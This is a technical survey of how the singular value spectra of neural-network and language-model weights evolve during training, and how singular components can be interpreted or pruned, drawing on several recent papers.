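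It is unclear whether plain gradient descent produces the same transition. Kothapalli and colleagues reported heavy tails after 10 steps at a learning rate of 2,000, but none of Liu's gradient-descent runs passed a stricter test that combined four measures of the tail. Liu also co-authored the earlier paper, so the results probably differ because the criteria and learning rates were different.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) explains heavy tails without tracking individual training steps. In its random-matrix model, power laws come from correlations in the data, a lower "temperature" during training and lower eigenvector entropy. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and we can't distinguish them from a power law alone.

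### Larger networks and weight decay

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracked the singular values of an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model during training. In all four, the largest values grew disproportionately fast and the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell. The paper defines effective rank as the entropy of the singular values divided by the rank, so its values aren't comparable with those from the version that takes the exponential of the entropy.

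This pattern resembles what the linear theory predicts, but one of the theory's conditions did not hold. In the linear solution, each layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions, so each mode has its own path through the network. Yunis and colleagues found no such match at the start of training and only a weak one later, mainly among the top singular vectors. The exact solution can therefore describe the pattern in these networks without fully explaining it.

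Weight decay strengthened the pattern. In the two-layer linear network it is easy to see why. If the penalty adds −λp and −λq to the two growth equations, the strength of a mode follows

da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a)/τ

so it settles at s − λ, or at zero if s is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, the example modes end at 9.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 19. With λ = 0.9 they end at 9.1 and 0.1, a ratio of 91. Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a layer by the same proportion at each step, but the gradient can make up the loss only for modes that reduce the error enough. Unlike a gap from early stopping, this one doesn't close with more training.

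Yunis and colleagues varied weight decay over several powers of ten. Increasing it lowered the effective rank in all four types of network, until the weights collapsed. It also aligned the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers more closely, but only in the language model.

Weight decay is not always necessary for weights to become low-rank. In a small transformer trained on modular addition with 30% of the data, low-rank weights and good generalisation appeared together, and only with weight decay. With 90% of the data, both appeared without it, but the weights were much larger and many small singular values remained that weight decay would have removed.

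### When the shape settles in language models

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when a language model's spectrum stops changing. They trained two GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, ranging from 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which removes the matrix's overall scale and leaves the shape of its spectrum.

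In GPT-2 Small, the shape of the singular value spectrum changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change in shape per step then dropped from a peak of around 0.01 to around 0.0001, and the loss improved much more slowly. The weights kept moving, as measured by their cosine similarity to the final weights. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, as does the shape of the spectrum, so this later movement must have been mostly in the singular vectors. A gap in a finished model may therefore date from early in training, although the singular vectors above it may have rotated considerably since then.

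Two features of the measurements make the stability look stronger than it is. First, singular values are non-negative and sorted in descending order, so any two spectra have a high cosine similarity. For example, the spectrum of a square noise matrix has a similarity of 0.85 with a flat one, while two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity near zero. Second, small changes can add up. A flat normalised spectrum of 768 values has a length of 0.036, so 400 steps of 0.0001 in the same direction would be enough to change it completely. The similarity to the final spectrum is better evidence against such drift than the small size of the steps.

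Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the change per step is eventually bounded by a multiple of the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. As the weights grow, a step of the same size changes their relative proportions less. Consistent with this, cutting the learning rate tenfold in their experiments reduced the movement at once, and weight decay, which keeps the weights smaller, increased it. The loss was lower in both cases, so a stable spectrum doesn't by itself indicate a better or worse model.

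The optimiser also affected how fast the spectrum changed. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, the shape of the spectrum in GPT-2 Small kept changing by about 0.001 per step under one learning-rate schedule. With Muon, it changed by about 0.0001 per step, and the loss was lower. Muon may also produce a flatter spectrum with fewer spikes than Adam, because it gives all the directions in an update nearly equal strength. These measurements can't confirm that, because a spectrum can change slowly whether it is flat or steep.

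### Does growing first mean mattering most?

In the linear network, the mode that grows first reduces the squared error most. Learning the mode with strength 10 removes 100 units of squared error, while the mode with strength 1 removes only one. But the user may care about something other than squared error. In data from a branching tree, the strong modes separate the main branches and the weak ones separate neighbouring leaves. A network that has learned only the strong modes could tell a bird from a fish but not a robin from a canary.

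Yunis and colleagues tested which singular values matter in larger networks by deleting half of them from every matrix except those in the final layer. The networks performed nearly as well as the full model when the top half was kept, but not when the bottom half was kept. This supports the idea that larger singular values matter more, but it gives little evidence about a small leading group, because half of a spectrum can be hundreds of values. In the earlier example with five values of 10 and five hundred of 1, the top half would hold 75% of the squared norm, but almost all of its values would be from the tail. A fairer test would remove the same squared norm from the leading group and from the tail, then compare how much performance drops.

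They also trained some networks on true labels and others on random ones. Both groups fitted their training data perfectly, but the inner layers of the networks trained on true labels had a much lower effective rank. A concentrated spectrum therefore often accompanies generalisation. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* likewise describes the correlation between heavy tails and model performance as robust.

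The best evidence that this correlation isn't causal comes from *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023), in which Wang, Engel and colleagues trained one small network in four ways on the same artificial task, always from the same initial weights.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
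| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | Bulk with a spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

A heavy tail doesn't guarantee good generalisation, even though heavier tails go with better results in this table. Wang and colleagues also trained a network that developed a heavy-tailed weight spectrum but had an R² of −0.48, which is worse than always guessing the average. A heavy tail can even come from the starting weights, if they are drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution.

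The networks that generalised better differed from the others in the direction of their large components. When the target depended on five input directions, the top 100 weight directions of the network trained with Adam were more closely aligned with those five than the other networks' were, and it generalised better. In the 2022 version of *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, a network trained on five target directions had exactly five outliers beside a heavy-tailed bulk.

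Making the leading singular value larger can also worsen generalisation. In experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues, one Adam step improved test performance at learning rates between 0.01 and 1. At rates above 1, the step was larger but the test error rose. After ten steps, the heaviest tails didn't coincide with better generalisation either. Liu also found no consistent relationship between how heavy the tail was and the test error.

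A component can become more relevant to the task even as it shrinks. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets, the largest eigenvalue of its feature matrix first fell and later rose. While it was falling, the matching eigenvector became more closely aligned with the labels.

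## What do the leading components of language-model weights correspond to?

Wang and colleagues knew which input directions mattered in their artificial tasks, so they could check whether the large components of the weights pointed along them. Nobody has such a list of directions for a language model, so researchers instead compare singular vectors with the activations that enter a layer, the words in the vocabulary, or the signals that attention heads pass to one another. In several of these comparisons, they have found meaningful components with singular values well below the largest.

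### Comparison with activations

*Small Singular Values Matter* compares a weight matrix's right singular vectors, its input directions, with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the layer's inputs vary without correlation. For the k-th right singular vector v_k, the overlap is

O_k = max_j |v_k · f_j|

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the eigenvectors. All the vectors have length one, so an overlap of 1 means that the singular vector lies exactly along an eigenvector.

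Even a random vector has some overlap, because the measure is the best match among many directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so the dot product of a random unit vector with one fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.036. The largest of 768 such products is typically about 0.12. For Llama, with 4,096 dimensions, the corresponding value is about 0.06.

In block 10 of BERT, the feed-forward up-projection matrix had outliers at both ends of its spectrum, with overlaps above 0.5. Overlaps were much lower inside the Marchenko-Pastur range. An overlap of 0.5 is far above chance, but the singular vector is still 60 degrees from the eigenvector, and only a quarter of its squared length lies in that direction.

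In Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B, the result depended on the type of matrix. The table lists the singular values in block 10 whose vectors had a clearly raised overlap.

| Matrix | Pythia 410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Largest | Largest |
| Key and value | Largest | Largest and smallest |
| Attention output | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Up-projection | Largest and smallest | Largest and smallest |
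| Gate | No such matrix | Largest and smallest |
| Down-projection | Largest and smallest | Hardly any |

Some results differed in other blocks. In block 15, Pythia's attention-output matrix did overlap with the activations at its largest singular values, but its down-projection matrix showed no overlap at its smallest. Llama's value matrix had a weaker overlap in that block. In Pythia's block 10, the largest components of every matrix type already overlapped with the activations after 1,000 training steps. The attention-output matrix later lost this overlap, and the smallest components of the feed-forward matrices developed an overlap only late in training.

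The overlap shows that a component has adapted to the data, and removing such components worsened the models' predictions. But the overlap doesn't show what the component's direction means. Plain gradient descent adds combinations of the layer's inputs to the rows of a weight matrix, so a direction along which the inputs vary strongly can appear in the weights whatever it represents. It could correspond to a topic, a position in the text or a massive activation. This covariance subtracts the mean, but that would not remove a massive activation.

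The measure also does not account for the variance along the matching eigenvector. A small singular value could belong to a high-variance direction that the layer suppresses or to a direction that is rarely active. Reporting the variance alongside the overlap would distinguish the two cases.

### Reading components as words

Since 2022, researchers have applied a language model's output matrix, which has one row per token, to the singular vectors of its other weights without running the model.

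To interpret a value-output product in GPT-2 Medium, the analyst computes its SVD and takes a singular vector from the output side, which has 1,024 entries, the width of the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each of the model's 50,257 tokens. The analyst then reads both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The method also works for feed-forward matrices if the analyst uses the singular vectors that have the width of the residual stream.

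Many of the resulting lists have an obvious theme. In one late head of GPT-2 Medium, the tokens at one end of a direction relate to fire and those at the other end relate to ice. Random matrices give lists without any theme, so the themes come from training. After a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered that word's probability more than deleting other directions did. But deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

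The first singular vector is often the exception, because its list tends to have very common tokens at one end and very rare ones at the other. When people rated the lists from GPT-2 Medium's up-projections, they usually found the first direction unreadable, the next ones often readable, and later ones less so. GPT-3's ratings of lists from three sizes of GPT-2 did not show this pattern. It found a theme in roughly 70% to 80% of the directions, regardless of their rank among the first 30. These ratings are weak evidence against the human ones because GPT-3 tended to report themes that weren't there, but the human raters had no objective threshold for readability either.

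A component can produce a list of common tokens even when frequency is only a small part of it. Suppose the rows of the output matrix have a standard deviation ten times as large along a frequency direction as along any perpendicular direction. A singular vector with a cosine of 0.2 to the frequency direction has only 4% of its squared length along it, but that part contributes 4 units of variance to the token scores, while the rest contributes 0.96. Frequency then accounts for about 81% of the variance and largely determines which tokens appear at both ends of the list. Removing the frequency direction from the output matrix and sorting the tokens again would show whether the component has another theme.

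Readable lists can also come from simple statistics about which words occur together, without any sophisticated processing. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and its components often have readable themes too.

The projection is most reliable near the end of the network, where few later layers can change a component's output. In early layers, far fewer of the word lists are readable. The projection has also had little success with query-key products, perhaps because attention often depends on grammar or position, which word lists don't express well. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) therefore applies it to value-output products, in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B heads that earlier research had linked to recalling facts.

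An intervention gives better evidence than a list. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found fixed directions in GPT-2 Small that favour "he" or "she" as the next word. How strongly the model activates them depends on the context. They could flip the predicted pronoun every time by changing the single number that sets the strength of such a direction.

### Signals between attention heads

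Some components carry signals that only other parts of the network use. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied them in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved. A duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads use that result to mark "John", and a mover head copies the unmarked name.

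To find the channel between two heads, Merullo and colleagues started from an existing measure, the composition score:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the value-output product of the earlier head and W₂ is a matrix of the later head. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high if W₁ writes into directions that W₂ reads. But for whole heads, the score was so noisy that pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

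They then replaced W₁ with one of its singular components, σuvᵀ. In this formula inputs are row vectors, so v is the output direction, and the score becomes

‖vᵀW₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

The singular value σ has cancelled. The score therefore depends only on where the component writes, not on how strong it is.

Splitting the earlier head into components helps because one component's high score can barely change the score of the whole head, as a rough calculation shows. In 768 dimensions, a random output direction scores about 0.036. If the later head's 64 singular values are equal, the highest possible score is 1/8, or 0.125. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the squared component scores when all 64 components of the earlier head are equally strong. If one of them reaches the maximum and the other 63 stay at the random level, the whole head scores about 0.039, which is less than a tenth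 above the random level.

In the real model, one component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The duplicate-token head sent information to the inhibition heads through two components. These components ranked second or third by singular value in their heads.

Setting the singular value of such a component to zero usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. The effect was modest, partly because several inhibition heads send similar signals, and it was weak for one of the four heads. A stronger test replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one singular vector. The sign and size of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. The component therefore encodes a name's position in the sentence, which a list of its top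 tokens would be unlikely to reveal.

Merullo and colleagues found such channels into the queries and values of later heads, but not into their keys. They chose heads whose interactions were already known, so we cannot infer from their results how many heads communicate this way.

### Which components does a task need?

Ahmad and colleagues decomposed all of GPT-2 Small's attention and feed-forward matrices and gave every singular component a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions on a task while switching off as many components as possible.

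For the sentences about John and Mary, about 9% of the components gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Selecting components through training preserved the predictions much better than a similar selection by size. The largest singular values are therefore a poor guide to which components matter for this task.

The masks do not show that the model can do without the other 91%, because a component that does the same thing for every prompt can look unnecessary. In the value-output and feed-forward matrices, switching off a component replaces its input with one from an altered prompt that has a different answer, so the test finds the components that must carry information about the original prompt. The method also worked less well on a task about choosing a larger number, where the exact-match score was only 0.33, although such a task can have several correct answers.

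Ahmad and colleagues interpreted individual components of head 9.6 by measuring how strongly different tokens activate them. The largest component responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to the others, which may be related to attention sinks. The seventh separated names from actions, with an average activation of +3.5 for names such as "Mary" and −4.4 for verbs such as "gave". The 28th responded to names in general, often more strongly at their first mention.

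### When query-key vectors match features

These interpretations assume that singular vectors align with features, the directions a network uses to represent something. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this assumption in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. Each token was a sum of a subset of 20 features in a 10-dimensional space. They trained an attention head to respond when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another.

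After training, the head's query-key product had one large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along the query feature, and its right singular vector pointed along the key feature. The leading component of this two-tier spectrum is therefore the one rule that the head learned.

They also proved when the match is exact. Let x be the query feature and let Σ = XXᵀ, where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the query. Under the theorem's conditions, the trained head has rank one and its left singular vector is proportional to

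Σ⁻¹x

If the features spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points along x. Otherwise it tilts away from the directions where the features are concentrated. For example, if a two-dimensional space has four times as much squared feature length along the horizontal axis as along the vertical one, the singular vector for a feature at 45 degrees from the horizontal lies at about 76 degrees. The tilt reduces interference from other features, but it makes the singular vector better at detecting the feature than at showing its direction.

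Real features are spread unevenly. When the researchers made the toy model's features as unevenly spread as they had estimated GPT-2's to be, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (an angle of at most about 41 degrees). Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ corrected much of this misalignment.

The toy model could learn several rules at once. With 20 pairs of features in a 50-dimensional space, all of them matched singular vectors. The researchers had set the rules' strengths to fall evenly from 26 to 7, and the singular values followed the same pattern. Every component had a clear meaning, but no large gap separated a leading group from the rest. If two rules had been equally strong, their singular vectors could have mixed.

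Nobody can observe the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. A head's attention score is a sum with one term for each of its singular components. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should supply most of the score. They measured this after subtracting the average score of the competing tokens, since attention depends on differences between scores.

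In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach a head's score in the heads examined, which earlier research had linked to the task with John and Mary. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this concentration, so it came from the directions and not from a few large values. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because each term also depends on how far the two tokens extend along its directions. For example, a component with a tenth of another's singular value contributes as much if both tokens extend a little more than three times as far along its directions.

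The count of one to four terms can make a score look simpler than it is, because positive and negative terms may cancel. For example, the terms 10, 8, −8 and −7 add up to 3, so the first term alone exceeds the total. Franco and colleagues also used a measure based on absolute values, which avoids this problem and showed the same trend during training. Some heads remained much less concentrated than others. We would expect a few dominant terms if singular vectors matched features, but these terms don't identify the features.

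*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition to trace circuits for individual prompts. This makes sense because the components that matter depend on the tokens and cannot be identified from the singular values.

The shape of the whole spectrum has been less informative so far. Across Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, query-key products can be sorted into a few groups by the distribution of their squared singular values, and a gamma distribution fits the average of each group well. Some patterns also follow depth, such as the spread of the squared values in Mistral 7B, which falls almost steadily from layer to layer. But the analyst chose the number of groups, and no one has yet linked the groups to what the heads do. Two heads can have identical singular values and respond to different features, so the groups can help in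 choosing which heads to compare but can't establish what a head does.

### Bilinear layers

Feed-forward blocks are harder to interpret because they apply a nonlinear function between their matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks with a simpler kind of block, the bilinear layer. It multiplies the input x by two matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. Along any chosen output direction, the layer's output is

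xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where Q is a symmetric matrix that the analyst can calculate from the weights. The vectors vᵢ are its eigenvectors and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. The singular values of Q are the absolute values of the λᵢ, but the eigenvalues also show whether a component raises or lowers the output. This description is exact and needs no data, although the analyst must first choose a meaningful output direction.

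Pearce and colleagues checked the method on a puzzle with a known answer. A network had to decide whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, about 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude was 0.04. The leading eigenvector looked like the target image and was sufficient for the task. The smaller components fitted quirks of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

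In ordinary digit classifiers, the top eigenvectors resembled strokes of the digit, and keeping only a few per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. But in networks trained without added noise, the top eigenvectors were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Image changes constructed from those pixels made the network misclassify digits. A leading component can therefore result from training and still represent overfitting.

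Pearce and colleagues took their language-model example from a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. They chose an output feature that is active on negation words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Together, the two components predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They say they picked this example by hand, but two eigenvectors also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the output features they tested in three language models.

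The pair of opposite eigenvalues has a simple explanation. The output feature should respond only when two inputs are present together, one that marks a negation and one that favours negative words. If perpendicular unit vectors a and b represent these two inputs, the layer has to compute their product:

(a·x)(b·x) = ¼((a + b)·x)² − ¼((a − b)·x)²

The eigenvectors are therefore proportional to a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. Neither eigenvector represents only negation or only negative sentiment. If only one of the two inputs is present, the eigenvectors' contributions cancel. An analyst who interpreted each eigenvector separately would miss the rule, because it depends on both.

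### More features than directions

Unlike singular vectors, features don't have to be perpendicular. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but a network that can tolerate some interference can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap, especially if few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

Before Franco and colleagues added the attention head, their toy model arranged its 20 features as ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. A single singular vector can represent both features in a pair, one at each end, much like the direction for fire and ice. Other arrangements fit the SVD less well. If three equally strong features are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, the two singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane are valid singular vectors. At most one of these axes can match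 a feature, and it would do so only by chance.

Overlapping features can also create a gap. Suppose a layer detects two features with an angle of about 11 degrees between them, and gives each its own perpendicular output of strength 1. If c is the cosine of the angle, the layer's two singular values are

√(1 + c) and √(1 − c)

With c = 0.98, the two singular values are 1.41 and 0.14, a tenfold gap. The leading input direction is the average of the two features, and the weak direction is their difference. If the features represented cats and dogs, the leading direction might appear to represent "pets". Removing the weak component, which lies below the gap, would make the layer's outputs for the two features identical, so the layer could no longer distinguish cats from dogs.

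Each attention head in GPT-2 Small has only 64 dimensions, fewer than the residual stream. When Franco and colleagues gave their toy head more feature pairs than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still matched features, but the least important features shared components. The strongest components in such a head may therefore be the easiest to interpret, while a weak one can mix several features.

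Pearce and colleagues likewise expect perpendicular eigenvectors to become harder to interpret when many components matter. Sparse autoencoders describe each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and these directions don't have to be perpendicular. But they learn the dictionary from activations, so it depends on the chosen data and doesn't by itself show how the weights use each direction.

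## Does a large gap mean that the network itself is low-rank?

A network that stores overlapping features may need every dimension it has, even if a few singular values dominate one of its matrices. Calling a network "low-rank" can mean that a weight matrix is close to a matrix of low rank, that the activations vary along only a few directions, or that the network's behaviour depends on only a few directions. A matrix with a tenfold gap may not be close to low-rank, because its many small singular values can together account for most of the squared norm. Weights that are close to low-rank can still produce high-dimensional activations, and even if the activations are low-dimensional, behaviour may not depend on the directions in which they vary most.

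### From weights to outputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and let Σ be the activation covariance of the inputs. The component of x along the input direction vᵢ has variance vᵢᵀΣvᵢ. The layer multiplies this component by σᵢ, so the output along uᵢ has variance

σᵢ² × vᵢᵀΣvᵢ

A leading singular value of 10 with an input variance of 0.01 gives an output variance of 1. A tail value of 1 with an input variance of 4 gives an output variance of 4, so the tail component contributes four times as much variance to the layer's output.

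The difference can be extreme for a whole matrix. In the table, the matrix is the earlier example, with five singular values of 10 and five hundred of 1, and only the inputs vary.

| Input variance along the leading five | Input variance along the other 500 | Leading group's share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99.75% |

The same happens when the weights are close to low-rank. With 55 small singular values instead of 500, the five largest account for 90% of the squared norm. But with the inputs from the second row, those five account for only 2% of the output variance, and the outputs spread over 55 directions.

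A layer of exactly rank five doesn't confine a transformer's activations to five dimensions, because each block adds its output to a residual stream that may already vary in every direction. Full-rank weights can also produce low-dimensional outputs, which happens when their inputs are low-dimensional. *Small Singular Values Matter* cites earlier evidence that transformers often have low-rank features even though their weights are not low-rank.

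The formula gives the variance along each uᵢ separately, but outputs along different uᵢ can be correlated. Suppose the two inputs with variances 0.01 and 4 have a correlation of 0.9. Then 97% of the two components' combined output variance lies along a single direction, which is about 25 degrees from the tail component's output direction and does not match any singular vector of W.

A better object to decompose is therefore

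WΣ^(1/2)

where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Multiplying WΣ^(1/2) by its own transpose gives WΣWᵀ, which is the covariance of the outputs. The squared singular values of WΣ^(1/2) are therefore the variances of the layer's outputs along their principal directions. We can call this list of singular values the data-weighted spectrum. There is no need to compute a matrix square root to get it. An analyst can run the layer on N centred inputs, stack the outputs into a matrix, and divide its singular values by √N.

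The data-weighted spectrum also gives the best low-rank replacement for the layer. If a matrix Ŵ replaces W and a bias preserves the average output, the average squared error in the output is the squared norm of (W − Ŵ)Σ^(1/2). By the Schmidt-Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, the best replacement of rank k keeps the first k terms in the SVD of WΣ^(1/2). This replacement is UₖUₖᵀW, where the columns of Uₖ are the output directions of those terms. Truncating W itself is optimal only for inputs with equal variance in all directions.

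The result depends on the chosen data, so a layer can have one data-weighted spectrum on English prose and another on computer code. A sample with too few tokens also limits the rank. Massive activations can dominate Σ, so the checks for extreme tokens still apply.

### From outputs to behaviour

An activation direction can have large output variance without affecting the network's predictions. For example, a language model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A direction that only adds the same number to every score could have the largest variance in the last layer and no influence on the model's behaviour.

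Later layers can also amplify a weak direction. Suppose a later part of the network converts the two outputs from the first example into contributions to one token's score by multiplying the leading component's output by 3 and the tail component's by 0.5.

| Component | Singular value | Input variance | Output variance | Later multiplier | Variance added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
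| Tail | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The leading component again matters more, but researchers can't tell why from the layer's weights or outputs. They can find out which directions affect behaviour only by changing them and measuring the result.

### Removing the spectrum in tenths

*Small Singular Values Matter* sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia 410M by size and divided them into ten equal groups. It then set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the increase in perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text worse.

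Removing the largest tenth of the singular values caused a large increase for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups further down the spectrum did less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. But in the feed-forward blocks' up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

Differences in input variance can explain how this is possible. An up-projection in Pythia 410M has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, so its random starting weights have singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5 in scaled units. A component at 0.5 produces more output variance than one at 1 if its input variance is more than four times as large, and input variances in a language model can easily differ by more than that. The researchers suggest that training can also store information in a non-square matrix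 by shrinking some singular values relative to others. In a square matrix, many singular values are near zero from the start, so shrinking them further has little effect.

This experiment, like the one in which Yunis and colleagues deleted half of each spectrum, provides little evidence about a small leading group. Pythia 410M has a width of 1,024, so each tenth contains about 102 singular values per matrix. The tenths also differ in output variance, so a fairer comparison would use groups with equal output variance.

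*Small Singular Values Matter* also reports experiments on fine-tuning BERT with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers removed a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left accuracy within the error bars of five runs, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. Removing the largest tenth afterwards reduced accuracy almost to chance. The paper's final version states that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

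The smallest tenth of singular values already mattered in Pythia's feed-forward blocks without any fine-tuning, so an early version's conclusion that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning is too strong. The order of steps in the BERT experiment also biases the result towards this conclusion, because a model that loses components before fine-tuning can repair the damage during fine-tuning, while a model that loses them afterwards can't. Fine-tuning the second model again after the removal would show how much of the difference comes from repair. The researchers also warn that pruning an aligned model could undo its alignment, but BoolQ doesn't test this because it measures reading comprehension.

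A network can even depend on components that training never changed. In another experiment, the researchers trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, freezing the first two layers of one at their random starting weights. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy, and the other reached 53.5%. The researchers then removed small singular values from the first two layers of each network until the removed values made up 80% of the sum. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had been trained on the outputs of random matrices, so they depended on the many directions that those matrices preserved.

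### When removing the tail helps

Experiments in 2023 with a method called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) gave very different results. LASER removes the smallest components from selected weight matrices of a trained language model, without retraining. Many matrices could lose well over 90% of their components before performance fell, and some removals greatly improved accuracy on a task.

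The result is compatible with the damage in Pythia because the interventions were different. LASER changes selected matrices, so the rest of the network can compensate for much of what is removed, whereas the Pythia experiment changed one matrix type in all 24 blocks at once. LASER also searches for the matrix and the amount of removal that work best on a task, so its best results are weak evidence about the tail of a typical matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* proposes fine-tuning as another reason, since LASER evaluated models without further fine-tuning, while an earlier group that found small values essential had fine-tuned its models before compressing them. This explanation is plausible, but the problem with the BERT experiment leaves it unproven.

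Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, describe LASER's search as impractical for rapid use, because it evaluates each matrix with passes over a full dataset. They found that only a small subset of matrices needs inspection, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the singular values identifies it. If G is the gradient of the loss L with respect to a weight matrix, then

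∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

A positive value means that slightly reducing σᵢ would lower the loss on this task. The formula doesn't contain σᵢ, so a large component can be harmful and a small one useful. However, the formula applies to small changes, and removing a component can be a large change.

The gradient also suggests why removing a component might help. If training has converged, these derivatives average to about zero on the training data, apart from the effect of weight decay. A clearly positive derivative on a new task therefore suggests a mismatch between the task and the training data. The component may still be useful for other text, so it isn't necessarily noise.

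Sreeram and colleagues also allow the rows of a matrix to cluster around several subspaces instead of one. Each group of rows can then be low-rank even if the matrix as a whole looks high-rank, and the spectrum of the whole matrix would not show this structure. For example, ten groups of rows that span independent five-dimensional subspaces give a matrix of rank 50.

Other researchers have ranked weight components by the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. When they removed low-curvature components from language models, the models recited much less memorised text. Arithmetic and recall of facts consistently got worse, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage did not. Such components can therefore be unnecessary for one task and needed for another, which an average over many tasks would hide.

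### Low-dimensional attention outputs

Activations can be concentrated without having a small leading group. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared what attention blocks add to the residual stream with the feed-forward outputs and the stream itself, using 10 million vectors of each type from language models. They subtracted the mean and excluded vectors of extreme length, so neither should explain their results.

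The entropy effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for the attention outputs and about 90% for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and four model families. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues also removed all components of each activation type, then added them back in order of size and counted how many were needed to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by the removal.

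| Activations | Share of dimensions needed | Number out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 39.1% | about 1,600 |
| Feed-forward output | 95.3% | about 3,900 |
| Residual stream | 96.9% | about 3,970 |

Even the "low-dimensional" attention outputs need about 1,600 directions in this test. Their effective rank of about 60% corresponds to almost 2,500 directions, so effective rank is not a reliable count of the directions that matter for predictions.

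To find the cause, Wang and colleagues expressed the variance along each output direction as the variance of the combined head outputs along the matching direction, multiplied by the squared factor by which the output matrix scales that direction. This is the same calculation as for a single weight component. The head outputs mainly determined the largest singular values, while the output matrix caused most of the decline in the tail.

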